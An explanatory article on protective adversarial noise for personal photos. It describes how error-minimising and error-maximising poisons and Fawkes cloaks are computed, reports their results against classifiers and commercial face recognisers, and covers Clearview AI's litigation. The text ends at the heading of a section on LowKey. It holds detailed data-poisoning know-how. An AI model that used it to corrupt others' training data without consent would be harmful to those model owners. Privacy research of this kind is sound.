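# Adversarial noise as a defence of personal photos against machine-learning scrapers

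## How scraped photos are used to train classifiers and recognise faces

Protective noise is a change to a photo's pixels, too small for most people to notice, that a user adds before posting the photo online so that machine-learning systems built on it fail. The user wants friends to see an ordinary picture. The trainer is the company, agency or researcher that scrapes the photo (collects it with an automated program) and then trains or runs a model on it. Researchers have designed protective noise against image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and face recognisers, which identify the person in a picture. These systems use scraped photos in quite different ways, and noise that defeats one may not affect the other.

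### Training a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network, in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. Training starts from a set of labelled pictures, for instance 50,000 photos that each carry one of ten labels such as "cat" or "ship". The trainer runs a picture through the network and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the correct label a low probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives a cat photo a 90% chance of being a cat, the loss is about 0.1, compared with about 4.6 for a 1% chance.

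The trainer then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall for each weight if that weight increased slightly. The trainer moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of pictures, going through the whole set many times. A photo can influence the finished network only through its gradient. If a photo's loss is already close to zero, its gradient is too, so the photo barely changes the weights. Error-minimising noise is based on this effect.

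A large network can memorise its training pictures, so low loss on them is little evidence that it can label new ones. Trainers therefore hold back a test set of pictures from training. The standard score for noise aimed at classifiers is clean test accuracy, the share of unperturbed test pictures that the trained network labels correctly. A low score is good for the user. With ten equally common categories, random guessing scores 10%, so if noise lowers accuracy to about that level, the network has learned nothing useful.

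### Recognising a face

A fixed list of categories works poorly for face recognition, because a service that covers millions of people and adds more every day cannot retrain its network for each new person. The standard approach instead uses a feature extractor, a network that turns a face photo x into a list of numbers g(x), called a vector or embedding. Its developers train it on a large collection of faces until two photos of the same person give vectors that are close together and photos of different people give vectors that are far apart. They then keep the weights fixed. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for its main experiments.

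The trainer then runs the extractor on every named photo it holds and stores the results, which form the gallery. To identify a new photo x, the system computes g(x), finds the gallery photo x′ that minimises the distance ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, and returns the name attached to x′. One photo is enough to add a person to the gallery, and adding it requires no further training.

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), a paper that presents a tool for cloaking face photos, describes a variant closer to an ordinary classifier. Trainers take an existing extractor, add a few layers on top and train only those layers to tell a given set of people apart. This is transfer learning, which saves data and computing time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also ran this set-up, but they consider it less typical of large services, which have no explicit list of the people they will have to name.

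A trainer can use a scraped photo to train a network or store it for comparison. If the photo is used for training, the noise has to affect the network's weights through thousands of small updates that also depend on everyone else's pictures, and the damage must still show when the finished network processes an ordinary photo. If the photo is stored for comparison, the weights don't change, and the noise only has to put the photo's vector in the wrong place, for example near that of another person's face, so that a later photo of the user doesn't match it. The research literature blurs this distinction. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues speak of "poisoning" a training set even where the extractor is fixed and the photos only enter a gallery. Readers who take the word literally will expect damage to the network, even though nobody is retraining it.

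### Clearview AI

The best-documented collector of personal photos is Clearview AI, a company based in New York. The US appeals judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, described its product as "a search engine for faces". The company scrapes photos from public websites, including social media accounts, and computes a "facial vector" for each. When a customer submits a photo of an unknown person, Clearview searches its enormous gallery for close matches and returns the other photos of that person, with links to the pages where it found them. Those pages can reveal the person's name, and sometimes also their friends, religion or politics.

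Shan and colleagues, relying on press reports, put Clearview's collection at more than 3 billion photos in 2020. The company profile *Clearview AI*, on the industry news site Biometric Update, now gives over 70 billion, while ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) gives more than 60 billion. No outsider seems to have counted the photos. Clearview also appears to use them in both of the ways described above. Its co-founder Hoan Ton-That said that a larger database helps to train the algorithm as well as to find matches, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*.

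Courts have done more to limit who may search Clearview's database than to limit the scraping. Hamilton wrote that Clearview's only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors since its settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, if not earlier. That settlement also gave Illinois residents a way to opt out. A separate class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face data is in the database led to a settlement worth a 23% stake in the company, with no new limits on its business. The appeals court threw out that settlement on 13 July 2026 on procedural grounds, because nobody had represented the people who stood to get the least money. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with a settlement that let the scraping continue.

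Britain has gone further, so far without result. According to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the country's data-protection regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and served it with an enforcement notice. A first tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Clearview argues that British law does not reach it as a foreign company because its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. In Canada, an appeal court in British Columbia ruled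 against the company in February 2026. A person who posts a photo still cannot count on the law to keep it out of such a gallery, which is why a remedy that users can apply themselves has drawn so much interest.

### From adversarial examples to protective noise

This defence grew out of a weakness in neural networks that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. For almost any picture x, there is a faint pattern δ such that x + δ looks the same as x to a person, but the network gives it a different label. Researchers call x + δ an adversarial example. Finding δ takes the same mathematics as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the gradient is calculated for the pixels instead. The gradient shows how the loss would change with each pixel, so one can nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Each nudge is tiny, but the effects add up over thousands or millions of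 pixels.

For about a decade, most researchers treated models' vulnerability to adversarial noise as a security flaw. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that uses this vulnerability for protection, with the owner of a picture adding noise to make models fail. It covers five families of protection, two of which matter for personal photos and recognition: filters that keep a recogniser from identifying a face, and unlearnable examples, which are training pictures whose noise makes the resulting model fail on ordinary pictures. Noise against image generators, meant to stop a model from editing a picture or imitating its style, is a different task with its own targets and measure of success.

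Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying weakness as durable because ten years of new network designs have not removed it. This is a fair reading of the record, but it means only that new adversarial examples can be found for each new network. A pattern computed in 2020 may not work against a network from 2026, and a photo that is already online still carries the old pattern.

The timing of the noise also matters. Some methods take effect at the moment of recognition and are worn by the person being photographed. Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that caused a recogniser to misidentify the wearer, and Komkov and Petiushko did something similar with a sticker on a hat. Shan and colleagues object that such accessories are conspicuous, and that designing them requires full access to the exact model in use, so an update to the model breaks them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see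 an advantage in the same situation, because the trainer has to commit to a model first and the wearer can then respond to it. Both points hold, but neither helps someone photographed by a stranger in the street, who has no control over the new photo and can only add noise to older ones.

Noise on posted photos therefore has to take effect in advance. It must spoil the training if the target is a classifier. Noise used against a gallery is mathematically close to an ordinary adversarial example aimed at the extractor, except that the noise is on the stored reference photo and the new photo is clean.

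### How large the noise may be

A digital colour photo stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The noise budget is the most that the noise may change any one of these numbers. A common budget is 8/255, which allows a change of up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The noise may change every number in the photo by the full amount, and even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers.

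A limit of this kind ignores where the change falls, although people notice changes much less in hair or foliage than on a smooth cheek. Shan and colleagues instead use a perceptual measure called structural dissimilarity (DSSIM), which is based on an index called SSIM. SSIM compares two pictures one small window at a time, by average brightness, contrast and how closely the patterns of light and dark agree. It equals 1 when the pictures are identical. DSSIM is commonly defined as (1 − SSIM) / 2, so 0 means no difference. Shan and colleagues keep their noise below a DSSIM of 0.007, which corresponds to an SSIM above 0.986, and describe it as imperceptible to the naked eye. No fixed formula converts one kind of limit into the other, so success rates measured under the two cannot be compared directly.

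### What the user controls

A user needs a model to compute the noise but has no access to the trainer's, so they use a substitute, called a surrogate model. They then hope for transfer, meaning that noise computed on one network also works on another. Adversarial examples often transfer, but this is not guaranteed. Shan and colleagues begin with the easy case, in which the user and trainer have the same feature extractor, because few large face models are publicly available. They later relax this assumption. Zhang and colleagues note that the burden of proof is the reverse of that in ordinary security research, where an attack on a model whose inner workings are known is already an informative warning. A protective tool has to work on the service that will process the photo, which its designers can seldom inspect.

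Most of the work shares a threat model, which sets out what each party can do. The user alters photos once, before upload, on a device such as a personal laptop. The user can change pixels but not labels, because the photo still plainly shows the same person and the trainer can attach the right name to it. The trainer is separate from the platform that received the originals. It scrapes continually, has ample computing power and wants to recognise many people, since, as Shan and colleagues remark, anyone who wants to follow one particular person can hire a private investigator. After collecting the photos, the trainer chooses how to process them and which model to use. The photos it later tries to identify, from a security camera or a stranger's phone, carry no noise. For face recognition, the usual measure is the protection rate, the share of those clean photos that the system fails to match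 to the user.

The terms for the user and the trainer vary between papers and can mislead. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the user the "attacker" and the trainer the "defender" because the methods come from research on attacks, though they note that this is odd. Zhang and colleagues call the user the "protector" and the trainer the "adversary".

The threat model does not specify how hard the trainer tries to overcome the noise. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a trainer that runs a fixed system on the photos as they are, one that routinely resizes or compresses them without knowing about the noise, and one that knows about the noise and tries to defeat it. They find that most protections have been tested mainly against trainers that adapt little or not at all.

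### The datasets

Nearly all the experiments use a handful of public collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories of animals and vehicles, 50,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures at the same size, in 100 categories, which leaves only 500 training pictures for each.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 categories, at sizes closer to those of real photos; to save computing time many researchers use only 100 of the categories.
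- FaceScrub has over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues let one celebrity at a time play the user.
- WebFace, in full CASIA-WebFace, has about 490,000 photos of some 10,500 people and serves mostly to train feature extractors.

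## The case for noise that leaves a classifier nothing to learn

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed protecting photos with noise that lowers a network's loss on them, whereas adversarial noise raises it. A photo with almost no loss barely changes a classifier, so during training the network gets the photo right while adjusting very little to what the picture shows. They call the noise error-minimising and the resulting photos unlearnable examples.

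This noise protects a photo by making the trainer's task easier. If the noise gives away the label of every cat photo in the training set, the network doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like. The pictures it has to label after training carry no such noise, so it can't rely on the noise to label them.

The ambitious claim is that a trainer can use the correct labels, train in the usual way and see the loss fall as expected, yet end up with a network that does little better than guessing on ordinary pictures.

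### Why a photo with low loss teaches little

The last layer of a classifier produces a score s_k for each category k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_i), where the sum runs over all categories. If the true label is y, the loss is −log p_y, which equals −s_y + log Σ exp(s_i). The derivative of the loss is p_y − 1 with respect to the true label's score and p_k with respect to the score of any other category k. Swersky derives these results in a note for a University of Toronto course. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains the derivative as the difference between the model's probability and what actually happened.

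Suppose a network gives a cat photo a 50% chance of being a cat. The gradient on the cat score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and training raises the score in proportion to the gradient's size. If noise brings the probability up to 99%, the gradient is −0.01, which is fifty times smaller. The gradients on the other scores shrink too, because they equal those classes' probabilities, which now add up to only 1%. Earlier weights in the network receive their gradients through these scores, so the photo's influence on the whole network falls by roughly the same factor.

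However, the noise cannot keep a photo from affecting the network at the start of training. The trainer's network starts from random weights and gives each of ten labels a probability of about 10%, so the gradient on the true label's score is about −0.9 for every photo, with or without noise. The noise can only make the loss collapse early, before the network has learned much from the picture itself, and the network has to learn something for that to happen. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their goal as a network that learns a strong correlation between the noise and the labels. Other researchers have since built on this description by explaining the noise as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in training and is missing from ordinary pictures.

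### How the algorithm works

Huang and colleagues write the problem as two nested minimisations:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f′(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f′ is the surrogate model, θ its weights, x a photo, y its label, δ the noise, L the loss and ε the noise budget. The inner problem is to choose the noise that minimises the surrogate's loss on a photo, and the outer problem is to choose weights that lower the same loss further. Adversarial training has a similar structure, but its inner problem is to choose the noise that maximises the loss.

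Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm alternates between the two parts:

1. Train the surrogate for M steps on photos that carry their current noise. M is 10 for CIFAR-10, 20 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet.
2. Hold the weights fixed and go through the photos. For each one, compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value and move the value by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss: x′ ← x′ − α · sign(∇L). Do this T times.
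3. Clip the noise after each move, so that no value ends up further from the original than the budget allows. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16/255 for ImageNet.
4. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed photos. If it is still above a threshold λ, go back to the first step.

The second step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount, α. Huang and colleagues set α to a tenth of the budget, or 0.8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10. With T = 20, a value can move 16 levels in one round, enough to cross from one edge of the budget to the other.

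They also say that M has to stay small compared with ordinary training, presumably because both halves of the loop lower the same loss. A surrogate that trained for long between rounds would lower that loss by learning to recognise the pictures, leaving little for the noise to reduce.

The noise comes in two forms. In the first, each photo gets its own pattern, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 patterns, and the loop stops once the surrogate's error falls below 1%. In the second, all photos in a category share one pattern, so CIFAR-10 needs ten. The algorithm adjusts the shared pattern slightly on each photo in turn, with T = 1 to keep the pattern from fitting any single photo too closely, and stops at 10% error. A fifth of the training photos is enough to compute the shared patterns, which can then be added to the rest.

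Shared noise, which adds the same pattern to every image in a category, is faster to make than noise generated for each image. For CIFAR-10, it takes about 10% of the time needed to train a classifier, compared with 60% for per-image noise. It also suits a person who keeps posting photos, because in face recognition each person is a category, so one pattern could in principle serve for every new selfie. But Huang and colleagues concede that shared noise is easier to expose. The same pattern recurs in every photo of the category, so a trainer who works it out could subtract it.

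The method does not depend much on the details of the loop. Huang and colleagues also computed per-image noise with L-BFGS, an older optimisation method, and found it only slightly less effective.

### Results when every training photo carries the noise

In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues added noise to the entire training set, trained networks on it from scratch and tested them on clean pictures. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, when trained without and with the noise.

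| Dataset | Random guessing | Noise per image | Noise per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.8% → 19.9% | 95.0% → 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 71.0% → 14.8% | 70.5% → 4.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 1% | 60.4% → 12.2% | 76.5% → 2.7% |

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, accuracy fell from 96% to between 8% and 9% with either form.

These are very large drops for noise that most viewers would miss, but "nothing to learn" overstates the per-image results. A network that labels 14.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly does about fifteen times better than chance, so it has learned something about them. Shared noise comes closer to leaving nothing to learn. The ImageNet figures need some care because the noise was twice as strong as on the smaller pictures. For the per-image test, Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the training photos to save computing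 time, which probably explains why the network trained on clean photos scores 60% in that column and not 76%.

They compared their noise with random noise and with ordinary adversarial noise, which maximises error, under the same size limit. They computed the adversarial noise in 20 steps on a network that had already been trained. When each image had its own noise, neither alternative did much harm, and the networks learned almost as well as they did from clean photos. Both worked much better when all the images in a category shared the same noise. Even random noise did, because any pattern that appears on all the cats and on nothing else reveals the label.

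That success came late in training, though. With shared random noise, the network first learned from the pictures and lost its accuracy on clean ones only after about 15 epochs, or passes through the training set, so a trainer who stopped at that point would have a working classifier. With shared error-maximising noise, accuracy peaked at 50%. With either form of error-minimising noise, it stayed below 23% throughout training. This last result may be the best evidence in the paper, since a trainer with even a few clean test pictures can keep the best version of the network from any point in training.

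The noise need not cover the whole picture either. Huang and colleagues placed shared noise on a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 picture, at a random position in each photo. Accuracy was 19.2%. With a patch of 8 by 8 pixels it was 87.2%, so the effect almost disappears when the patch is too small. To imitate users who compute their noise separately, they also gave each photo noise from one of two independently made shared sets. Accuracy rose to 25.4%, so the effect was still strong.

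### Other networks and other datasets

All the noise in these experiments was generated with ResNet-18, but it transferred to other networks. On CIFAR-10, per-image noise cut accuracy to 18.9% for ResNet-50 (a deeper version of the same design), 20.3% for DenseNet-121 (which connects its layers differently) and 29.0% for VGG-11 (an older, simpler design). Shared noise cut accuracy to 17% or less for all three. This is good transfer by the standards of adversarial examples, but all four networks process pictures in broadly the same way, through layers of small local filters.

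A user may not have the trainer's other photos, and Huang and colleagues tested this case in two ways. In the first, they made per-image noise for the "ship" photos in CIFAR-10 and added those photos to CIFAR-100 as an extra category, so they computed the noise on one collection and trained the network on another. By the end of training the network failed on clean ships, though earlier it had recognised about 60% of them, perhaps because ships share features with other categories in CIFAR-100.

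For the second test, they computed shared noise on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and added it to CIFAR-10. They matched the categories by eye, so cars got the noise made for wagons, horses got the noise for zebras, and deer got the noise for oxen. Accuracy fell to around 10%, which is chance level, for three different networks, though the networks learned some useful features in the first epoch. When only four of the ten categories carried the noise, the classifier could not recognise those four, but its accuracy on the other six was unaffected.

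The second result is more encouraging for ordinary users because it suggests that somebody could compute good patterns once, on public pictures, and share them. But users would still have to know roughly which category the trainer will assign to a photo. That is easy for faces, where the category is a name, and much harder for a holiday snapshot that could be labelled "beach", "dog" or "umbrella".

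### The face study

Huang and colleagues then tested the method on face recognition, the case that worries people most. They used WebFace, a collection of photos of 10,575 people, and set aside a fifth of each person's photos for testing. They picked 50 people at random to stand in for users and added noise to all of their training photos, leaving the other 10,525 people unprotected. They computed the noise with a ResNet-18 and photos of 100 people from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces that a real user could also download. The trainer's network had a different design, Inception-ResNet.

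The trained network correctly identified the 50 protected people in 16% of their clean test photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. Random guessing among 10,575 names would be right less than 0.01% of the time, so the network had learned a fair amount about the protected faces, but too little to be of much use for recognising them. The noise worked even though unprotected people made up almost the whole training set. This does not contradict the finding that protecting only part of a dataset does little to reduce overall accuracy, because here each user protected every photo in their own category.

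The problem appeared when the researchers used the same network for face verification, which checks whether two photos show the same person. Without using the list of names, they compared the network's internal vectors for the two photos and counted a match if the vectors were similar enough. They tested 6,000 pairs of clean photos, half of which showed the same person twice. The network still performed well on the protected people, though somewhat less well than on the others.

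A verification system's performance depends on the threshold its operator sets for a match. A stricter threshold misses more true matches but lets fewer false ones through. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair of photos of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair of photos of different people. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

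Huang and colleagues next added noise to every photo in WebFace, trained a second network on them and tested it on 6,000 pairs of photos from LFW, a separate collection of faces. The AUC fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. The network trained on clean photos rated a pair showing different people as a better match than a pair showing the same person about once in 400 comparisons, while the network trained on protected photos did barely better than chance.

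So the noise can stop a network from learning what faces have in common, but only if the network has clean photos of almost nobody. The first network learned to tell faces apart in general from photos of the 10,525 unprotected people, and this ability extended to the 50 people it had failed to learn by name. Huang and colleagues point to earlier work in which photos of 2,622 people, about a quarter of WebFace, were enough to train a good feature extractor. They conclude that preventing a network from learning to extract features is much harder than making data unlearnable for a classifier.

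A service like Clearview AI can use other people's faces to learn how to compute its vectors. A user who protects every photo with error-minimising noise may therefore spoil a classifier that has to learn to link their face to their name, yet still be easy to find in the service's gallery.

### The opposite recipe

Huang and colleagues had concluded that, for noise made separately for each image, only the error-minimising kind works. Within months Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got better results with the error-maximising kind. They first train a network on clean photos and then freeze it. With its weights θ* fixed, they look for the noise that makes its loss as high as possible:

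max over δ of Σ L(f(x_i + δ_i; θ*), y_i), subject to ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

This is the standard way to compute an adversarial example, except for its scale. Fowl and colleagues took 250 gradient steps per photo, compared with 20 for Huang and colleagues. The photo then goes into the training set under its true label.

In a second version, called class-targeted, the noise pushes all photos of one category towards the same wrong category. For CIFAR-10, the wrong category was three places down the list of labels, so every cat photo came to look like a frog to the frozen network.

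On CIFAR-10, with a noise budget of 8/255, the first version cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.6% to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Four other networks ended between 6% and 11%. In the same comparison, error-minimising noise left accuracy at 19.9% and random noise left it at 90.5%. The targeted version showed its advantage on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. It cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%, and to 3.6% with half the noise budget, while the untargeted version left accuracy at 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the untargeted version pushed most photos towards a few categories, so the noise did little to distinguish the labels and the network ignored it.

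Fowl and colleagues also repeated the face study, with 50 protected people among 10,525 others. The network recognised the protected people 8% of the time, half the rate Huang and colleagues found. The comparison is a little unfair, because Fowl and colleagues computed their noise on a face network already trained on WebFace, whereas Huang and colleagues relied on 100 celebrities from elsewhere. Fowl and colleagues report no verification test, so their result doesn't resolve the problem of the feature extractor.

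The two methods have different requirements. Once its network is trained and frozen, the error-maximising method alters each photo separately, so new photos can be processed as they arrive. Fowl and colleagues object that error-minimising noise needs the entire training set at once, though the transfer tests with ImageNet and CelebA show that it does not always. Their own error-maximising method needs a network trained on clean pictures of the right kind, which they list as a limitation. They see social media companies as the likely users, since a company holds everyone's clean photos and could alter them all before showing them to the public. The company would also have a commercial motive, because the noise would keep competitors from training on its data.

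### Why high-loss photos also spoil training

Photos with high loss have large gradients, so by the original argument, a network should learn a great deal from them, and it does. Fowl and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 fitted its perturbed training photos with 99.99% accuracy but scored 6.2% on the clean originals of the same photos.

Their explanation is that adversarial noise carries real information about the wrong category. Noise that makes a frozen network classify a dog as a cat adds faint features that the network uses to recognise cats. These features are invisible to people but occur in ordinary cat photos and help to classify them. The trainer's network receives the perturbed photo with the label "dog" and learns to associate cat features with "dog", so it later labels ordinary cats "dog". This also explains the scores below chance, because the network consistently applies a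 wrong rule instead of guessing.

Fowl and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways. With class-targeted noise, the new network confused exactly the pairs of categories the noise had linked. They then kept the perturbed photos but changed the labels to the categories the frozen network assigned them, so the dog with cat features was labelled "cat". Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.3% to 75.7%, even though nearly all the training labels now looked wrong to a human.

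Most of the useful information was in the perturbed photos rather than in the frozen network's labels. To test how much the labels pass on by themselves, the researchers had the frozen network label house-number photos with CIFAR-10 categories and trained a new network on those. It reached only about 30% accuracy. In a further test, they removed every cat photo from the relabelled training set. The network still learned to recognise ordinary cats, using only photos of other things with cat features added.

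This evidence is strong for error-maximising noise, but the field's argument about vanishing gradients explains only error-minimising noise, even though both ruin a classifier. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) lists overfitting as the explanation for error-minimising noise and fragile features of the kind just described as the explanation for error-maximising noise.

It is also unclear why 250 steps succeeded where 20 had failed. Fowl and colleagues' figures support the idea that more steps make stronger noise, since ResNet-18's accuracy was 16.5% with noise made in 50 steps, 9.9% with 100 and 6.3% with 250. But *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) compares networks by the highest accuracy they reach during training, and finds that extra steps do not lower it. If so, some of the gain from 250 steps would disappear against a trainer who saves the network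 when its accuracy peaks.

### The two recipes since 2021

Zhang and colleagues place these two papers at the start of research on unlearnable examples, and most later methods compare themselves with both. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) retested the two methods in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 with the usual random flips and crops. Accuracy was 91.5% on clean photos, 24.8% with error-minimising noise and 19.1% with the class-targeted, error-maximising noise of Fowl and colleagues. Both methods therefore worked, but the second was much weaker than in its original paper, where the same kind of noise left 7.3%. Without the flips and crops, the error-minimising noise was the stronger of the two, leaving 21.4% accuracy against 35.9%. It also took less than half an hour to compute, while the error-maximising noise took about 11 hours.

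All these accuracies come from trainers who take the photos as they find them and train a new network from scratch. In 2021 both teams reported that adversarial training restores most of the lost accuracy. Other researchers have since tried compression, filters and networks already trained on other pictures against the noise. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on keeping data out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of noise as often fragile under common training methods and routine changes to the pictures.

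## The case for cloaks that mislead face recognition

Error-minimising noise can stop a classifier from linking a face to a name, but it still leaves the trainer with a working feature extractor. Cloaks are designed on the assumption that the trainer has one. A cloak alters a face photo so that the extractor maps it to a vector far from those of the person's real face, and the recogniser then stores the person's name with that misleading vector.

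Shan and colleagues built Fawkes on this idea. They claim that a model trained on cloaked photos learns the wrong features for the user. It still recognises the cloaked photos, so the trainer notices no problem, but it mistakes an ordinary photo of the user, such as one from a street camera, for a photo of somebody else. They wanted the errors to go unnoticed because a trainer who discovers that one person's photos are useless may start looking for countermeasures.

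### How Fawkes makes a cloak

Fawkes starts by choosing a target, a person whose face the extractor represents very differently from the user's. It picks K people at random from a public collection and averages the vectors of each person's photos to get a centre C_k. The target T is then

T = argmax over k of [ min over x of ‖g(x) − C_k‖ ]

where g is the feature extractor and x runs over the user's photos. The inner part is the distance from a candidate's centre to the closest of the user's photos, and Fawkes takes the candidate for whom this distance is greatest. The target only gives the search a direction, so the trainer need not have any photos of that person.

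Next, Fawkes pairs each of the user's photos x with a random photo x_T of the target and looks for the cloak δ that solves

min over δ of ‖g(x_T) − g(x + δ)‖ + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

The first term pulls the photo's vector towards the target's. The second penalises visible change. Here |δ| is the structural dissimilarity (DSSIM) between the cloaked photo and the original, and ρ is the limit of 0.007. A cloak with a DSSIM of 0.005 incurs no penalty, while one with 0.009 incurs 0.002λ, so a larger λ increases the penalty for exceeding the limit. The optimiser takes 1,000 steps per photo.

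Shan and colleagues start with what seems the simpler approach, pushing the vector as far as possible from the user's own. They then switch to pushing it towards a target, because this makes the search faster and because unlimited pushing can produce extreme vectors that a trainer could spot as anomalies. Each photo also gets a different cloak, which is harder to find and subtract than noise shared by all of a person's photos.

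Finally, the user has to keep unaltered photos offline, or at least unlinked from their name, for instance by removing tags from friends' pictures, because a trainer with enough unaltered, named photos can still learn the real face.

### An example in two dimensions

Real extractors return hundreds of numbers per face, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose that Alice's real face lies at (0,0) and that Fawkes has moved all her gallery photos to (8,0). Bob's uncloaked photos lie at (3,1). A camera takes an ordinary photo of Alice, which the extractor places at (0,0). This photo is 8 away from her gallery photos but only √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, away from Bob's, so the system returns Bob's name. If Alice had posted unaltered photos, they would lie close to (0,0) and the system would have identified her.

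The cloak works only if it moves the photos far enough. If it only gets them to (2,0), they are closer to the new photo than Bob's are, and the system names Alice. The gallery must also contain someone like Bob, whose photos are closer to the new photo than Alice's cloaked ones. If the only other person in the gallery is at (−9,0), Alice's cloaked photos are still the closest match, and the system names her unless it rejects matches beyond a certain distance.

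Shan and colleagues used photos from PubFig, a collection of 65 public figures, to test how well cloaks work when a model covers few people. The protection rate was 68% when the trainer's model covered two people and exceeded 99% when it covered more than six. A gallery the size of Clearview AI's therefore favours the user in this respect, since it almost certainly contains many people who look somewhat like her.

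In this example, the cloak protects Alice less if the system returns a list of the closest people instead of a single name, because she would be second on the list.

### From one extractor to another

For their experiments, Shan and colleagues trained four feature extractors by pairing each of two face datasets, WebFace and the larger VGGFace2 (3.1 million photos of 8,631 people), with each of two network designs. The trainer then applied transfer learning to one of these extractors to identify the people in PubFig or FaceScrub. One of those people served as the user and had cloaked training photos.

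When the user and trainer used the same extractor, the protection rate was 100% for all four extractors. On FaceScrub, this held for any DSSIM limit above 0.005, so the limit of 0.007 left a small margin.

The cloaks worked less well on extractors other than the one used to compute them. Shan and colleagues computed cloaks on one extractor, ran the cloaked photos through another and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The photos had landed among the target's on the first extractor, but moved only slightly towards them on the second, much like Alice's photos at (2,0).

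Shan and colleagues therefore made the user's extractor harder to fool by giving it ten more epochs of adversarial training, on faces carrying noise designed to mislead it. An ordinary extractor reacts strongly to some faint patterns that barely affect any other network, and an optimiser will use them because they move the vector with little change to the photo. Adversarial training removes many of these weaknesses, so the optimiser has to change features that the extractor relies on more heavily. Other extractors are more likely to rely on those features too, because they also have to tell faces apart. Shan and colleagues took this idea from research by Demontis and others, who had linked a model's robustness to how well noise computed on it transfers to other models.

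The protection rate of these robust cloaks was 100% in 27 of the 32 combinations of user's extractor, trainer's extractor and photo collection, and between 95% and 99% in the other five. However, the advantage depends on who has the more robust extractor. The rate fell to 64% when the trainer's extractor had undergone much more adversarial training than the user's.

Shan and colleagues also tested the cloaks against a trainer who trains a whole network from scratch, using WebFace with one person's photos cloaked and more than 10,000 other people's left unaltered. The network failed to recognise that person in any of their clean photos, so the cloaks did better than error-minimising noise had done on the same collection. As with that noise, the result does not show whether the network would still give two clean photos of that person similar vectors, which a gallery search needs.

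### Tests on commercial services

Fawkes became well known for its results against three commercial services whose models the researchers could not inspect: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and the Chinese service Face++, which Alipay uses to verify payments. Shan and colleagues collected 82 good photos of one member of their team, in varied lighting and poses. They uploaded 50 as training photos and used the other 32, without cloaks, to test whether the service recognised that person. They ran the test on each service once with unaltered training photos, once with ordinary cloaks and once with robust cloaks. The table gives the protection rates.

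| Service | Unaltered photos | Ordinary cloaks | Robust cloaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The differences between the services fit the account of transfer. Microsoft's service has a separate training step, so it probably fits part of a model to the uploaded photos, which is the case Fawkes was designed for. Amazon's scores how similar the new photo is to the stored ones and reports a match if the score is high enough. Ordinary cloaks rarely lowered the score enough to prevent a match. On Face++ they never worked, but robust cloaks made with the same network design worked every time. This is the most persuasive evidence that adversarial training helps, because nothing else in the test changed.

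The test is weak evidence that Fawkes protects people in general. Even if the 32 photos were independent, success on all of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. They are not independent, because they all show the same person, and some faces may be much easier to cloak than others.

### LowKey's objections and its method

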